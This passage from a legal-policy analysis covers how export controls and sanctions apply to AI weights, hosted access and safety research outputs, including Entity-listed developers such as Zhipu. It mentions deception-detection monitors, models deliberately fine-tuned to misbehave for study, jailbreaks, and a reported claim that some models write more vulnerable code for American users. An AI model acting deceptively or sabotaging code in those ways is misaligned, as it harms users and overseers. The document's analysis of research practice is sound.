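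The cloud opinions apply more easily to fine-tuning through an API. The researcher has used the host's computing capacity and received answers, so there is no obvious release, even though her work produced new weights that the host now holds. If the host lets her download those weights, or a LoRA file of adjustments to a closed model, it transfers unpublished material, and the rules for closed weights apply.

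A host can also release technology by helping users, because the 2009 opinion doesn't exempt unpublished instructions or consulting. An engineer can explain a public manual to a foreign researcher over a video call without raising an export issue, but she releases source code if she shares her screen to show the private code that runs the model. Support teams that work with foreign researchers can reduce this risk by publishing their documentation and keeping private code out of calls.

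As of December 2026, whether a host needs a license usually doesn't depend on these distinctions. General-purpose closed weights are normally EAR99, so the host could send them to most foreign researchers without a license. The distinctions matter when the researcher works for an organization on the Entity List or lives in an embargoed country, or when BIS has sent the developer a letter. For a hosted open model, the host could lawfully send the published weights, so access to their activations adds little, unless the model is a private fine-tune.

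### The pre-release framework

Ten days before the first letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) to create a voluntary system for examining advanced models before release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to set up a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. They would also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers could give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on which trusted partners could use it early.

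The order states that it is not intended to create a mandatory license for releasing models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the Anthropic episode made the system mandatory in practice. On the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in early July. It reportedly finished the still-unpublished framework in early August.

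Kessler gave this argument some support in July. A congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, and Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer may therefore delay or narrow access to a new hosted model for researchers abroad, even when BIS has issued no order.

### What developers add by contract

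Export law does not restrict most use of hosted models, but major developers' terms limit it to countries on a published list. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking API traffic from countries outside its list, including China. These rules generally depend on the user's location rather than citizenship, so a Chinese citizen in Boston can have an account, while an American's account may not work during a visit to Shanghai.

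Some providers also restrict access based on who owns the customer. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it doesn't serve, such as China. A London laboratory with a Chinese majority owner could therefore lose access to Anthropic's models even though BIS wouldn't require a license to send the laboratory an answer.

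In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organizations that wanted certain advanced models through its API to have someone show a government ID from a supported country. This check helps catch false accounts, but it doesn't necessarily show whether someone is a foreign person under the EAR. A driver's license, for example, doesn't normally show whether its holder has a green card.

The June order exposed this gap because Anthropic needed to sort its users by nationality and couldn't. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. This advice applies to a university that gives fifty researchers access through one account, since the university may be the only party that knows who they are.

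Both OpenAI and Anthropic have offered outside researchers API credits, which pay for prompts and answers but don't provide the weights. A researcher who needs activations usually has to negotiate a separate agreement. The companies' ordinary terms also restrict using outputs to build competing models, so a team that plans to train a small model on a large one's answers should get written permission first.

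Developers can also require access to researchers' data. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and it acknowledged that this policy had real drawbacks with customers. The policy could be a serious problem for a laboratory testing the model on unpublished software flaws or confidential interviews, because the laboratory would have to leave that material with Anthropic.

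## Research results that can themselves be controlled

When a researcher studies a model, export controls apply separately to the material she produces, such as code, notes, altered weights and test reports. An unpublished report on an open-weight model can be subject to the EAR even though anyone may download the model. A finding about a closed model can be outside the EAR if it comes from fundamental research and the researcher intends to publish it.

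The EAR generally cover research results only if they are technology or software. A survey of how often a model flatters its users is probably neither, since nobody needs it to develop, produce or use anything. But code is software, and a detailed laboratory procedure is technology. Whether a team can share these freely before publication depends mostly on section 734.8 of the EAR.

### Fundamental research

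In that section, as of 17 August 2026, BIS defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons". Technology or software that arises from such research is outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. The exclusion applies before publication, so a professor in Michigan can discuss unfinished results with a Chinese student for two years without making a deemed export.

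The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* notes that the research doesn't have to take place at a university. Nonprofit laboratories and companies can also qualify, although a company that normally keeps its results as trade secrets would struggle to meet the definition.

Section 734.8 judges the intention to publish largely by whether the researchers are free to publish. Results from a failed experiment that nobody gets around to writing up should therefore remain excluded from the EAR. A result becomes subject to the EAR after a deliberate decision to keep it confidential.

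A sponsor may review a paper before publication without ending the exclusion if the review only protects patent rights and delays publication only temporarily. The sponsor may also check that the researchers haven't inadvertently revealed confidential information it gave them. An AI company that lets academics examine a closed model can therefore check their draft for unpublished details of its architecture. If it can also veto conclusions it dislikes, the academics are not free to publish, and their unpublished results lose the exclusion until the company gives up the veto or the veto expires. Oregon State University's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* warns that accepting some sponsors' requirements can destroy the exclusion and expose both the researcher and the university to penalties.

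Secrecy terms in government grants have a similar effect. If an agency reserves the right to refuse publication, or bars foreigners from the project, the results qualify only after the researchers have satisfied those controls and are free to publish. A simple reminder of export law in the grant doesn't have this effect.

The exclusion covers a project's results but not its inputs. If a company lends a university its private training code for a study that the university will publish, the paper and the students' own new code are outside the EAR. The company's code is still subject to the EAR, and showing it to a Brazilian student is a deemed export, even if the rest of the project is open.

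A developer that plans to release a model's weights openly later could argue that an early copy already counts as published, because section 734.7 covers material submitted to researchers doing fundamental research. Relying on this argument would be risky, because the material has to be meant for release "if accepted for publication or presentation", which fits a journal article better than a product launch.

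### Interpretability methods and private fine-tunes

Suppose a team develops a method for detecting deception from a model's activations. If the team is doing fundamental research and plans to publish the method, its foreign members can work on it from the first draft. If a company keeps the method as a trade secret, the code and notes are subject to the EAR. They would probably be designated EAR99, so the company could still share them with most foreign researchers.

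Using a general method for reading activations on a dangerous model shouldn't change the method's classification. Many technology entries on the Commerce Control List cover only what is "required" for a listed item. The Bureau of Industry and Security limits that word to the part of the technology that is peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance. In its example, a product is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Techniques A, B and C get a manufacturer to 399 MHz, and adding D and E raises the speed to at least 400 MHz, so only D and E are "required". The method for reading activations is like A, B and C, because it also works on harmless models and isn't what makes a model dangerous. The record of a particular run could be classified differently if it contains controlled information.

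Whether a fine-tuned model is subject to the EAR depends partly on whether the team intends to release the weights or only a paper about them. Safety researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave so they can study the fault, then publish the experiment but withhold the weights. The paper is outside the EAR, but the withheld weights are subject to it, as is any private fine-tune. A note in BIS's definition of technology says that modifying an item's design creates a new item, which supports treating a fine-tune separately from the original model. The note concerns designs in general, so it applies to weights only by analogy.

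Most of these private models would be EAR99. A harder case is a model that a team has stripped of safeguards and trained on laboratory protocols to see how much it could help an attacker. It might produce controlled information on request, but it is unclear whether that makes the weights themselves controlled technology. *Regulating Transfers of AI Algorithms, Training Data and Models*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes how international control standards apply to models as open to interpretation. A team that has built such a model would be wise to treat it as controlled.

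### Reports of security flaws

Entry 4E001 covers technology for developing intrusion software. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), the entry doesn't control information about the discovery of a flaw, or the exploit, which is the code that takes advantage of the flaw. Instructions for developing such code can fall under the entry, but not when a researcher sends them to the people responsible for fixing the flaw. A researcher in Boston can therefore send a full private report to a software company in Seoul, even if neither ever publishes it. The August 2026 text of the EAR in the eCFR still refers to this exclusion.

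The exclusion doesn't cover sending the same instructions to a colleague at another university who is merely curious, because she isn't responsible for fixing anything. If the researcher intends to publish, he can usually rely on the fundamental research exclusion instead. He needs to take more care with government recipients. BIS gives the example of an American security specialist who trains the staff of a partner company in Country Group D:1, which includes China. The company's own security team can receive controlled material without a license, but the specialist needs one if government officials or their consultants attend.

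Technical information sent under this exclusion is normally EAR99, so it remains subject to the EAR. This matters when the developer is on the Entity List, which the next section covers.

A jailbreak doesn't fit entry 4E001 well, because a prompt that gets a model to answer a forbidden question isn't software that breaks into a computer. The model's answer may be more sensitive than the prompt.

### Tests of biological and chemical capability

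Developers test whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The testers write questions, record the model's answers, compare them with experts' answers and compile a report. The questions, answers and transcripts can be controlled technology if they contain enough technical detail. A score of 60 correct answers out of 100 is almost certainly not controlled, because it contains no information about how to make anything.

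The EAR control technology for producing listed pathogens, toxins and chemical precursors. They also cover technology for some laboratory equipment, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended those controls in January 2025 with its rule *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology*. These controls apply to a test transcript just as they do to a laboratory manual.

The recipient's nationality greatly affects whether a license is needed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) removed the license requirement for most listed pathogens and toxins, and the related technology, going to members of the Australia Group. The group has 43 members, including the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Technology for producing two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, still needs a license for every destination. The Federal Register's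 *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) renumbered the entries for both toxins but kept the controls in force.

An answer written by a machine can still be controlled. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that the legal definitions depend on what information is necessary for, regardless of who or what produced it. The article also argues that making a model available to the public doesn't make its answers published, since each answer goes to one user. If the model has only repeated a public textbook, the text should still be outside the EAR. But the model may have combined scattered facts into guidance that appears in no single source, and an expert can need hours to determine which it has done.

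The article reports an experiment by the Law Reform Institute, a policy organization. Its testers asked models from four leading American developers about several categories of military items, without using jailbreaks. They worked with an expert who had classified such items for the State Department. Every model produced information that the State Department's rules would probably control in at least one category. The testers didn't build anything from the answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the information was accurate.

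Those rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), cover military items and the technical data for them. The items include certain military-related toxins and pathogens, according to *Controlled Items*, a guide from OHSU, a medical university in Oregon. The ITAR are stricter than the EAR about research and publication. Their exclusion for fundamental research applies only at accredited American universities, so a company or nonprofit that tests models can't use it. Posting the results online doesn't free them from the ITAR either, because a government agency must first approve this kind of public release, according to the February 2026 text on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal regulations. A team that took a result out of the EAR by posting it could therefore violate the ITAR.

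### Whether the controls hinder biosecurity work

Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that rules meant to keep weapons knowledge from spreading may be making an attack more likely. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Good tests need a small pool of specialists, many of whom are foreign.
2. Sharing questions, answers or reports with them can be an export, even inside one American office.
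3. Government permission can take a month or more, but competing developers want to finish testing within weeks.
4. Developers may therefore leave out the foreign experts or cut the testing, and release a model whose dangers nobody has found.

The authors also worry about the limits on US persons' support for biological weapons. An American who gets a model to describe steps toward a weapon might fear that she has helped design one. They think good-faith testing shouldn't count as support, which seems clearly right, but they want BIS to say so explicitly.

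The 2023 change for Australia Group members weakens the second step under the EAR. A British specialist can usually see EAR-controlled pathogen technology without a license, as the authors acknowledge. Their example of a Canadian writing test questions about ricin falls under one of the remaining exceptions. The problem is more serious for specialists from countries outside the group, such as Brazil or China. Under the ITAR, it affects nearly every foreign specialist, because even the exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents.

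The last step is plausible, but the article doesn't name a test that a developer shortened or canceled because of export controls. Its best evidence is an October 2025 submission to the White House in which OpenAI listed export controls among "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general permission to test. OpenAI has an interest in lighter rules, but it also has direct experience of the problem.

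BIS's figures give the argument some support. In 2021 it approved about 1,000 applications to send listed pathogens, toxins and related technology to Australia Group members and denied none. BIS concluded that these exports posed little risk and stopped requiring most of the licenses. If applications for testers from other low-risk countries have been approved at a similar rate, the case for another exemption is strong.

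One reason to keep the controls is that a dangerous procedure is equally useful to an attacker whether it comes from a weapons program or a safety test. A set of test answers may even be more useful than a model's raw output, because experts have corrected the mistakes. BIS gave a related reason for its January 2025 rule, warning that biotechnology combined with AI could strengthen the military capabilities of countries of concern, according to *Hic Sunt Dracones* (2025), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale.

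An exemption that protected anyone who claimed to be testing a model would also weaken the limits on US persons' support for weapons programs.

Bloomfield and colleagues accept part of this case. They note that a developer may be responsible if its public model gives controlled information to foreign users, which is a good reason to test the model carefully. They ask for clear guidance, faster decisions, and a license exception and matching ITAR exemption for approved organizations, but they don't propose abolishing the controls. Conditions might include screening staff, allowing access only to people from low-risk countries, keeping records and accepting audits.

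This kind of exemption seems better than either the current rules or a general exemption for safety research. It would let a developer bring in a known specialist quickly, while someone who simply claimed to be a tester would still need permission. It would do less for researchers from countries the government considers risky, however good their work is.

### Holding back a hazardous result

Suppose a university team in California tests an open-weight model and intends to publish everything, but one transcript contains a detailed and apparently workable procedure for making a controlled toxin. The team publishes the model's score and keeps the transcript private, which is surely the responsible choice.

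Until the team decides to restrict the transcript, a Chinese member can read it under the fundamental research exclusion, assuming that only the EAR applies. After that decision, the transcript is subject to the EAR under section 734.8, so showing it to him again would be a deemed export and would probably require a license. If the team had a policy from the start of never publishing such details, the exclusion probably never covered them.

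Under the EAR, a team is therefore freer to publish a dangerous result to everyone than to share it only with a few trusted colleagues. This works badly for safety research, which may need to keep some results private. The Law Reform Institute faced a similar choice in its experiment and didn't disclose which categories of military items it had tested.

A temporary delay is easier to manage. If the team postpones publication for 90 days so that a developer can repair a flaw, but remains free to publish at any time, it still intends to publish. If it signs an agreement not to publish during those 90 days, it has accepted a restriction, and the exclusion may not apply until the restriction expires. Section 734.8 expressly allows a temporary delay for patents but doesn't mention one for safety repairs. A team that needs to share the details with foreign members before publication should keep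 control of the publication date.

For results that should stay private permanently, a team can separate the hazardous details from the rest. It can put the method, the scores and a general description in a paper that everyone on the project may read and discuss, and put the transcripts in a restricted file. The team classifies that file under both sets of rules before deciding who may open it. Just Security recommends that AI laboratories adopt technology control plans, which universities and defense companies already use for sensitive work. These plans include screening staff, training them in export rules, securing the files and logging who uses the models. This takes work, but it lets a team keep its foreign members on most of the project.

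## Studying a model whose developer is on a restricted list

Researchers who find a flaw in a model often report it privately to the developer. The Entity List restricts what people send to a listed organization, not what they receive from it, so reporting a flaw to a listed developer can require a license from BIS even though downloading its model does not.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, US companies may deal with listed organizations and buy from them. BIS has no jurisdiction over imports, but it treats any transaction with a listed organization as a red flag that calls for extra checks. For example, someone buying American equipment from a listed company should find out whether the company got it legally.

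### Zhipu's listing

The Chinese developer Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, grew out of research at Tsinghua University. BIS added it and nine related companies to the Entity List on 16 January 2025, saying they advanced China's military modernization through AI research. The rule in the Federal Register (2025) requires a license to send them any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. BIS reviews license applications with a presumption of denial, and license exceptions are generally unavailable.

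In a statement reproduced by Geopolitechs, Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not materially affect its business. The company has kept releasing open models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) note in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that GLM-5.2 came out under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model.

Safety researchers have good reason to study these models. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) cite this finding in their November report on Chinese models. They add that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released, and that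 removing its safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

### Downloading the model or paying for access

A team in California that downloads GLM-5.2 from a public website doesn't need a license, because it sends Zhipu nothing that is subject to the EAR. The team can also give copies to foreign colleagues because the weights are published.

Published weights aren't subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), however the developer trained the model. The think tank CNAS (2026) says that Chinese developers use smuggled American chips, and General Prohibition Ten bars people from dealing in an item when they know of an export violation connected with it. But the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* explains that this prohibition applies to items subject to the EAR, so it covers the smuggled chips but not the published weights.

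The team could instead pay Zhipu to run the model. BIS says the EAR do not in themselves prohibit bank transfers to listed organizations. A customer who knew that the service ran on smuggled chips would face more legal risk, because General Prohibition Ten also covers financing illegally exported items.

For most customers, the prompts matter more than the payment. An ordinary question contains no technology, but a researcher who pastes in private source code or uploads unpublished laboratory protocols for fine-tuning is sending software or technology to Zhipu. Under BIS's cloud opinions, the user is responsible for that export. Even EAR99 code would need a license, unless it came from fundamental research that the team intended to publish.

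A facility can't realistically expect fifty researchers to make this judgment before every prompt. It can avoid the problem by running the open weights on its own machines or using an American host that doesn't pass prompts to Zhipu. Companies already do this with other Chinese models. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), and neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

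A customer might also contract with a foreign subsidiary that BIS has not listed. BIS does not automatically apply a listing to legally separate subsidiaries, but the customer has to make sure that nothing reaches the listed parent. That would be hard to establish if the parent's engineers run the servers.

### Publishing a study or reporting a bug

The team does not need a license to publish a study of GLM-5.2, even though Zhipu's engineers may read it and use it to improve the model. If the study is fundamental research, the team can also send Zhipu a draft for comment without one.

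Private reports are harder to classify. A short warning that the model gives dangerous answers is probably not technology. A report with a tested fix or working exploit code probably contains technology or software, and it remains subject to the EAR if the researcher doesn't intend to publish it.

The exclusion in entry 4E001 for reporting security flaws doesn't remove the license requirement, because a report sent under it is normally still EAR99. A researcher in Boston who can privately send exploit instructions to a software company in Seoul without a license would therefore need one to send the same file to Zhipu.

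The researcher has a few lawful options:

- She can publish the report, for example by posting a repair in a public code repository.
- If the report comes from fundamental research and she intends to publish it, she can send it to Zhipu first. She should keep a record of that intention and remain free to publish.
- She can apply for a license and explain how the repair would protect users, but she would have to overcome the presumption of denial.

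These rules fit badly with normal security practice, in which researchers give a developer time to repair a flaw before describing it publicly. Advance warning is less useful for an open model than for a hosted one, because a repair doesn't reach copies people have already downloaded, but it would still help Zhipu protect its hosted users and correct the next release.

A conversation can raise the same issue. BIS allows people in the United States to sell goods to a listed company's visiting employee, as long as they don't know that he plans to take the goods abroad without permission. But telling him about unpublished technology can be a deemed export. For example, a researcher in California could make a deemed export by explaining an unpublished repair to a visiting Zhipu engineer.

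### Running a joint project

BIS says companies may do fundamental research with universities on the Entity List, because the results are outside the EAR. The same reasoning should apply to a listed company. A Californian team could therefore work with Zhipu to study whether a monitor can detect deception in GLM-5.2, if they intend to publish the results and accept no restrictions on doing so.

The team would still have to check what it brings to the project. Its private testing code is an input, not a result, so sending it to Zhipu would need a license. BIS also warns that research stops being fundamental if a participant restricts publication of the methods, which could easily happen if Zhipu wanted to keep training details secret. The team would do best to use only public code and data, and to agree in writing that both sides can publish the methods.

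Zhipu's links to the Chinese military are a further concern. People connected to a military cyber intelligence unit visited its Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), which summarizes the House committees' findings. Nobody has disclosed what they discussed. A US person needs a license to knowingly support work that serves military intelligence, even with published material, though the visits don't show that every Zhipu project serves that purpose. A joint project on measuring flattery seems low-risk, but one on finding software flaws would be very hard to justify.

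### How Treasury sanctions differ

The Treasury Department's Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List has a much wider effect than the Entity List. When Treasury blocks a company, US persons generally may not provide funds, goods or services to it or receive them from it. The ban also covers any company if blocked persons own 50 percent or more of it.

BIS's listing of Zhipu did not impose these sanctions. If Treasury later imposed them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the usual statute for such measures, downloading GLM-5.2 could count as receiving something from a blocked company, and the team would need a Treasury license or an exemption.

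An exemption in IEEPA, which Congress added in 1988 and broadened in 1994, might apply. It denies the president authority to regulate, directly or indirectly, imports or exports of "information or informational materials" in any format or medium. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, compact disks and artworks. The exemption doesn't protect certain exports that fall under export controls, or acts that violate the espionage laws.

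The argument that the exemption covers open weights is reasonable. The statute's list of examples is not exhaustive, a weights file contains information in the ordinary sense, and published weights are outside the EAR. In 2020, two federal courts relied on the exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, but those cases were about the videos and other content that people shared. Unlike videos, weights are mostly useful for running a program, so Treasury could argue that they are a tool, much as Rozenshtein does in the First Amendment debate.

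Treasury's regulations also limit the exemption to material that is "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. A finished weights file meets that condition, but future answers from a hosted model do not, nor does a new model that researchers plan to build with Zhipu. The regulations also exclude substantive alterations or enhancements, so a private repair for Zhipu would be difficult to defend as exempt.

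The exemption therefore plausibly covers a free download of finished weights, but the courts have not settled this, so a university shouldn't rely on it without advice from Treasury. An American website might remove the files, since hosting them for Zhipu could count as a service to a blocked company.

| Activity | With Zhipu on the Entity List, December 2026 | If Treasury also blocked Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
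| Downloading open weights | No license | Uncertain; depends on the exemption for informational materials |
| Paying for hosted access | Payment generally allowed; license for any item subject to the EAR in the prompts | Generally barred without a Treasury license |
| Publishing an independent study | No license | Generally allowed |
| Sending a private bug report or code | License if subject to the EAR | Probably barred without a Treasury license |
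| Running a joint project | No license for fundamental research; check the inputs | Mostly barred without a Treasury license |

Treasury's permission would not always be enough, because BIS can require its own license for exports to some blocked persons. According to the Entity List FAQs, if a blocked person is also on the Entity List, the BIS requirement applies even when Treasury has licensed the transaction or its regulations exempt it.

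### DeepSeek and the firms awaiting a decision

More Chinese companies could soon join Zhipu on the Entity List. In 2025, an interagency committee approved listings for DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. The Trump administration held them back to avoid tension with Beijing, according to a Reuters report described in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting Chinese military and intelligence operations. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security, according to *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times, 2026).

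The committee's approval doesn't create a license requirement until BIS publishes a listing. If BIS listed DeepSeek on the same terms as Zhipu, researchers could still download its open models, but they would face new limits on private reports and shared code. A laboratory working with DeepSeek would be wise to keep the project publishable from the start in case BIS does list it.

In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web reported that the agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The House committees say federal investigators found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the American models' answers.

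The accusations don't make it unlawful to download the resulting models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms bind the people who opened accounts with them, not someone who later downloads a Chinese model. But distillation could give the government a reason to list more companies. It can list a company if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that the company has acted, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. BIS says the conduct doesn't have to involve items subject to the EAR, so the government could list a company for distillation without first proving that a model's answers are controlled technology.

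### The Alibaba listing and the affiliates rule

On 23 November 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions and six companies connected with the cloud company Megaspeed to the Entity List. BIS cited a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't state that any diversion occurred. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that Alibaba called the listing erroneous and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

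The listing covers all items subject to the EAR, but it doesn't extend to Alibaba, because BIS does not apply a subsidiary's listing to its parent unless the entry says so. The listing therefore doesn't require a researcher to get a license before sending a private EAR99 report to the Qwen team in China, if she has checked that the report won't go to Apex or be put to a prohibited use.

BIS's affiliates rule, now suspended, would extend the restrictions on listed organizations to any company in which one or more of them together own at least 50 percent, as the supply-chain company Z2Data explains. If Zhipu owned 30 percent of a laboratory in Singapore and another listed company owned 25 percent, the rule would cover the laboratory because their combined share is 55 percent. Listing a subsidiary would still not affect its parent.

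As of early December, the suspension, which the Bureau of Industry and Security extended in November, was due to run until 10 January 2027. Unless the Bureau extends it again, a person sending private code to the Singapore laboratory will then need a license. ArentFox Schiff warns that searching the government's Consolidated Screening List won't be enough, because the list doesn't name every affiliate and small private companies don't always publish who owns them.

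The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. It added Alibaba and the search company Baidu in June 2026. This list mainly affects the Pentagon's own purchasing and does not impose the Entity List's license requirement.

### Direct limits on using Chinese models

Export controls don't stop Americans from downloading Chinese models, so officials who want to restrict the use of these models need other laws. Some government departments have banned Chinese models, including DeepSeek, but companies may still use them, according to a July 2026 CNBC story quoted on Slashdot.

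Several governors, including those of Texas, New York and Virginia, also banned DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025. These orders can affect public universities, depending on how each state defines its agencies and devices. A university should check whether its state's ban covers only DeepSeek's app, which sends data to the company, or also a downloaded model that runs offline.

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Defense Department to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems and limits contractors' use of it in work for the department. A university laboratory with a Defense Department contract could therefore face a restriction that other laboratories at the same university do not. Grants fund most academic research, and their terms may differ, so a laboratory needs to check its own award.

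Congress has considered wider measures, including the No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in 2025, which would bar federal agencies from buying or using models from China and some other countries, with possible exceptions for research. In September 2026, lawmakers advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Neither bill would stop a private university from studying a Chinese model using its own computers and money.

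Bills about research partners could hurt universities much more than having to change models would. In 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP complained in *Fox in the Henhouse* that Pentagon-funded researchers could in many cases still work with organizations on the Entity List. Representative John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, proposed restricting such work. His bill would also end Pentagon funding for universities that run joint institutes with Chinese universities, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military*. A university could then lose money for a safety project because of an unrelated institute.

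### The House chairmen's proposals

On 20 November 2026, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, published a report on Chinese open-weight models after an investigation that began in April. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes an inquiry into the models' origin, training and possible distillation. The inquiry used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as examples.

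Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the report makes 12 recommendations. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose an American open-weight initiative, systematic testing of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" (a list of the models inside a product). The recommendations are not law. If Congress adopted the ban on contract work, it could cover a university's federal research contracts, but its effect on grants would depend on the wording.

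The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually funded a $5 billion program to replace. They argue that a model could be harder to remove because a company can download, adapt and rename it, then put it in another product without disclosing its origin. That risk is a good reason to require a bill of materials but a weaker reason to ban the models, since a company that knows which model it uses can plan to replace it.

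Security is another reason for limits. Senator Cotton's office wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick in July 2026 that Chinese models write more vulnerable code when the user is American, and that defense contractors use Cursor, whose coding agent is based on Moonshot's Kimi. If the claim about code is right, even an offline copy could cause harm, because the flaws would be in the software it helped write. In an April 2026 letter, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees had also told Airbnb that Chinese models "manipulate what they say and suppress what they do not".

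But companies choose these models for practical reasons. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes the chairmen acknowledging to DoorDash that Chinese open models can offer competitive performance, lower costs and more customization. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, compares open models to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and many US military systems. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that years of chip restrictions did not stop China from narrowing the gap. They report that Chinese open models account for roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models.

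A ban on American use also does little to stop foreign attackers. The House report describes breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions in the fall of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American procurement rule would not have kept the model from that attacker, but research on the model might have helped the banks prepare.

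Limits on federal contracts and critical infrastructure seem reasonable where a hidden flaw could do serious damage and another model could be used instead. The case for restricting a laboratory that tests GLM-5.2 on an isolated machine is much weaker, because the laboratory is looking for those flaws and no other model would have the same ones. Any ban that covers universities should therefore exempt this testing, with conditions such as keeping the model off networks that hold sensitive data. Otherwise, the ban would hinder the systematic testing that the chairmen recommend.

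## European and British rules on open and closed models

The European Union regulates AI models through two laws. The dual-use regulation controls exports from the EU, and the AI Act puts duties on those who supply models inside it. Both have looser rules for some open models, but a model can qualify as open under one law and not the other. The United Kingdom has similar export controls but does not appear to have any counterpart to the AI Act in force.

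### What European export law excludes

Regulation 2021/821 requires authorization to send anything listed in its Annex I out of the EU. According to its preamble, exporters can include researchers and people who transmit items electronically. A laboratory in Munich that emails a listed file to São Paulo is exporting it, while sending the file to Paris normally needs no authorization. The regulation has no general equivalent of the US deemed export rule, so showing the file to a Brazilian colleague in Munich is not an export.

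The *EU list of dual use items* (2025) contains two exclusions that matter to researchers. One covers information "in the public domain", meaning technology or software that is available without restrictions on its further dissemination. Copyright restrictions don't disqualify it. The US definition of published material is almost the same, so open weights that meet it should normally meet the European one. But the EU text is shorter and lacks the US examples of subscriptions, conferences and drafts sent to journals, so a European exporter has less to rely on in a borderline case.

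The other exclusion covers "basic scientific research", meaning work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles rather than to reach a specific practical goal. The US exclusion for fundamental research depends instead on whether the researchers are free to publish and intend to. Suppose one team studies how a neural network represents false statements, while another builds a lie detector for a company's chatbot. If both plan to publish, both can qualify in the United States. In the EU, only the first clearly qualifies, and it does so even if it keeps its results private.

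The exclusion for basic research also applies only to technology, whereas the US one covers software as well. If a European authority decided that weights were software, the exclusion would not cover unpublished weights from a basic research project. The European Commission (2021) has published non-binding guidance on these rules for research organizations. The EU last updated the list in November 2025 and did not change its general notes, according to the European Union's *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

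Great Britain applies its own version of an earlier EU regulation, which has both exclusions, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulation. The Export Control Act 2002 also bars British ministers from using export orders to restrict ordinary scientific communication, or to stop people making information generally available, unless the restriction is necessary and goes no further than it has to. A minister who wanted to require a licence for releasing open weights would probably have to meet that test.

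### Whether the control lists name model weights

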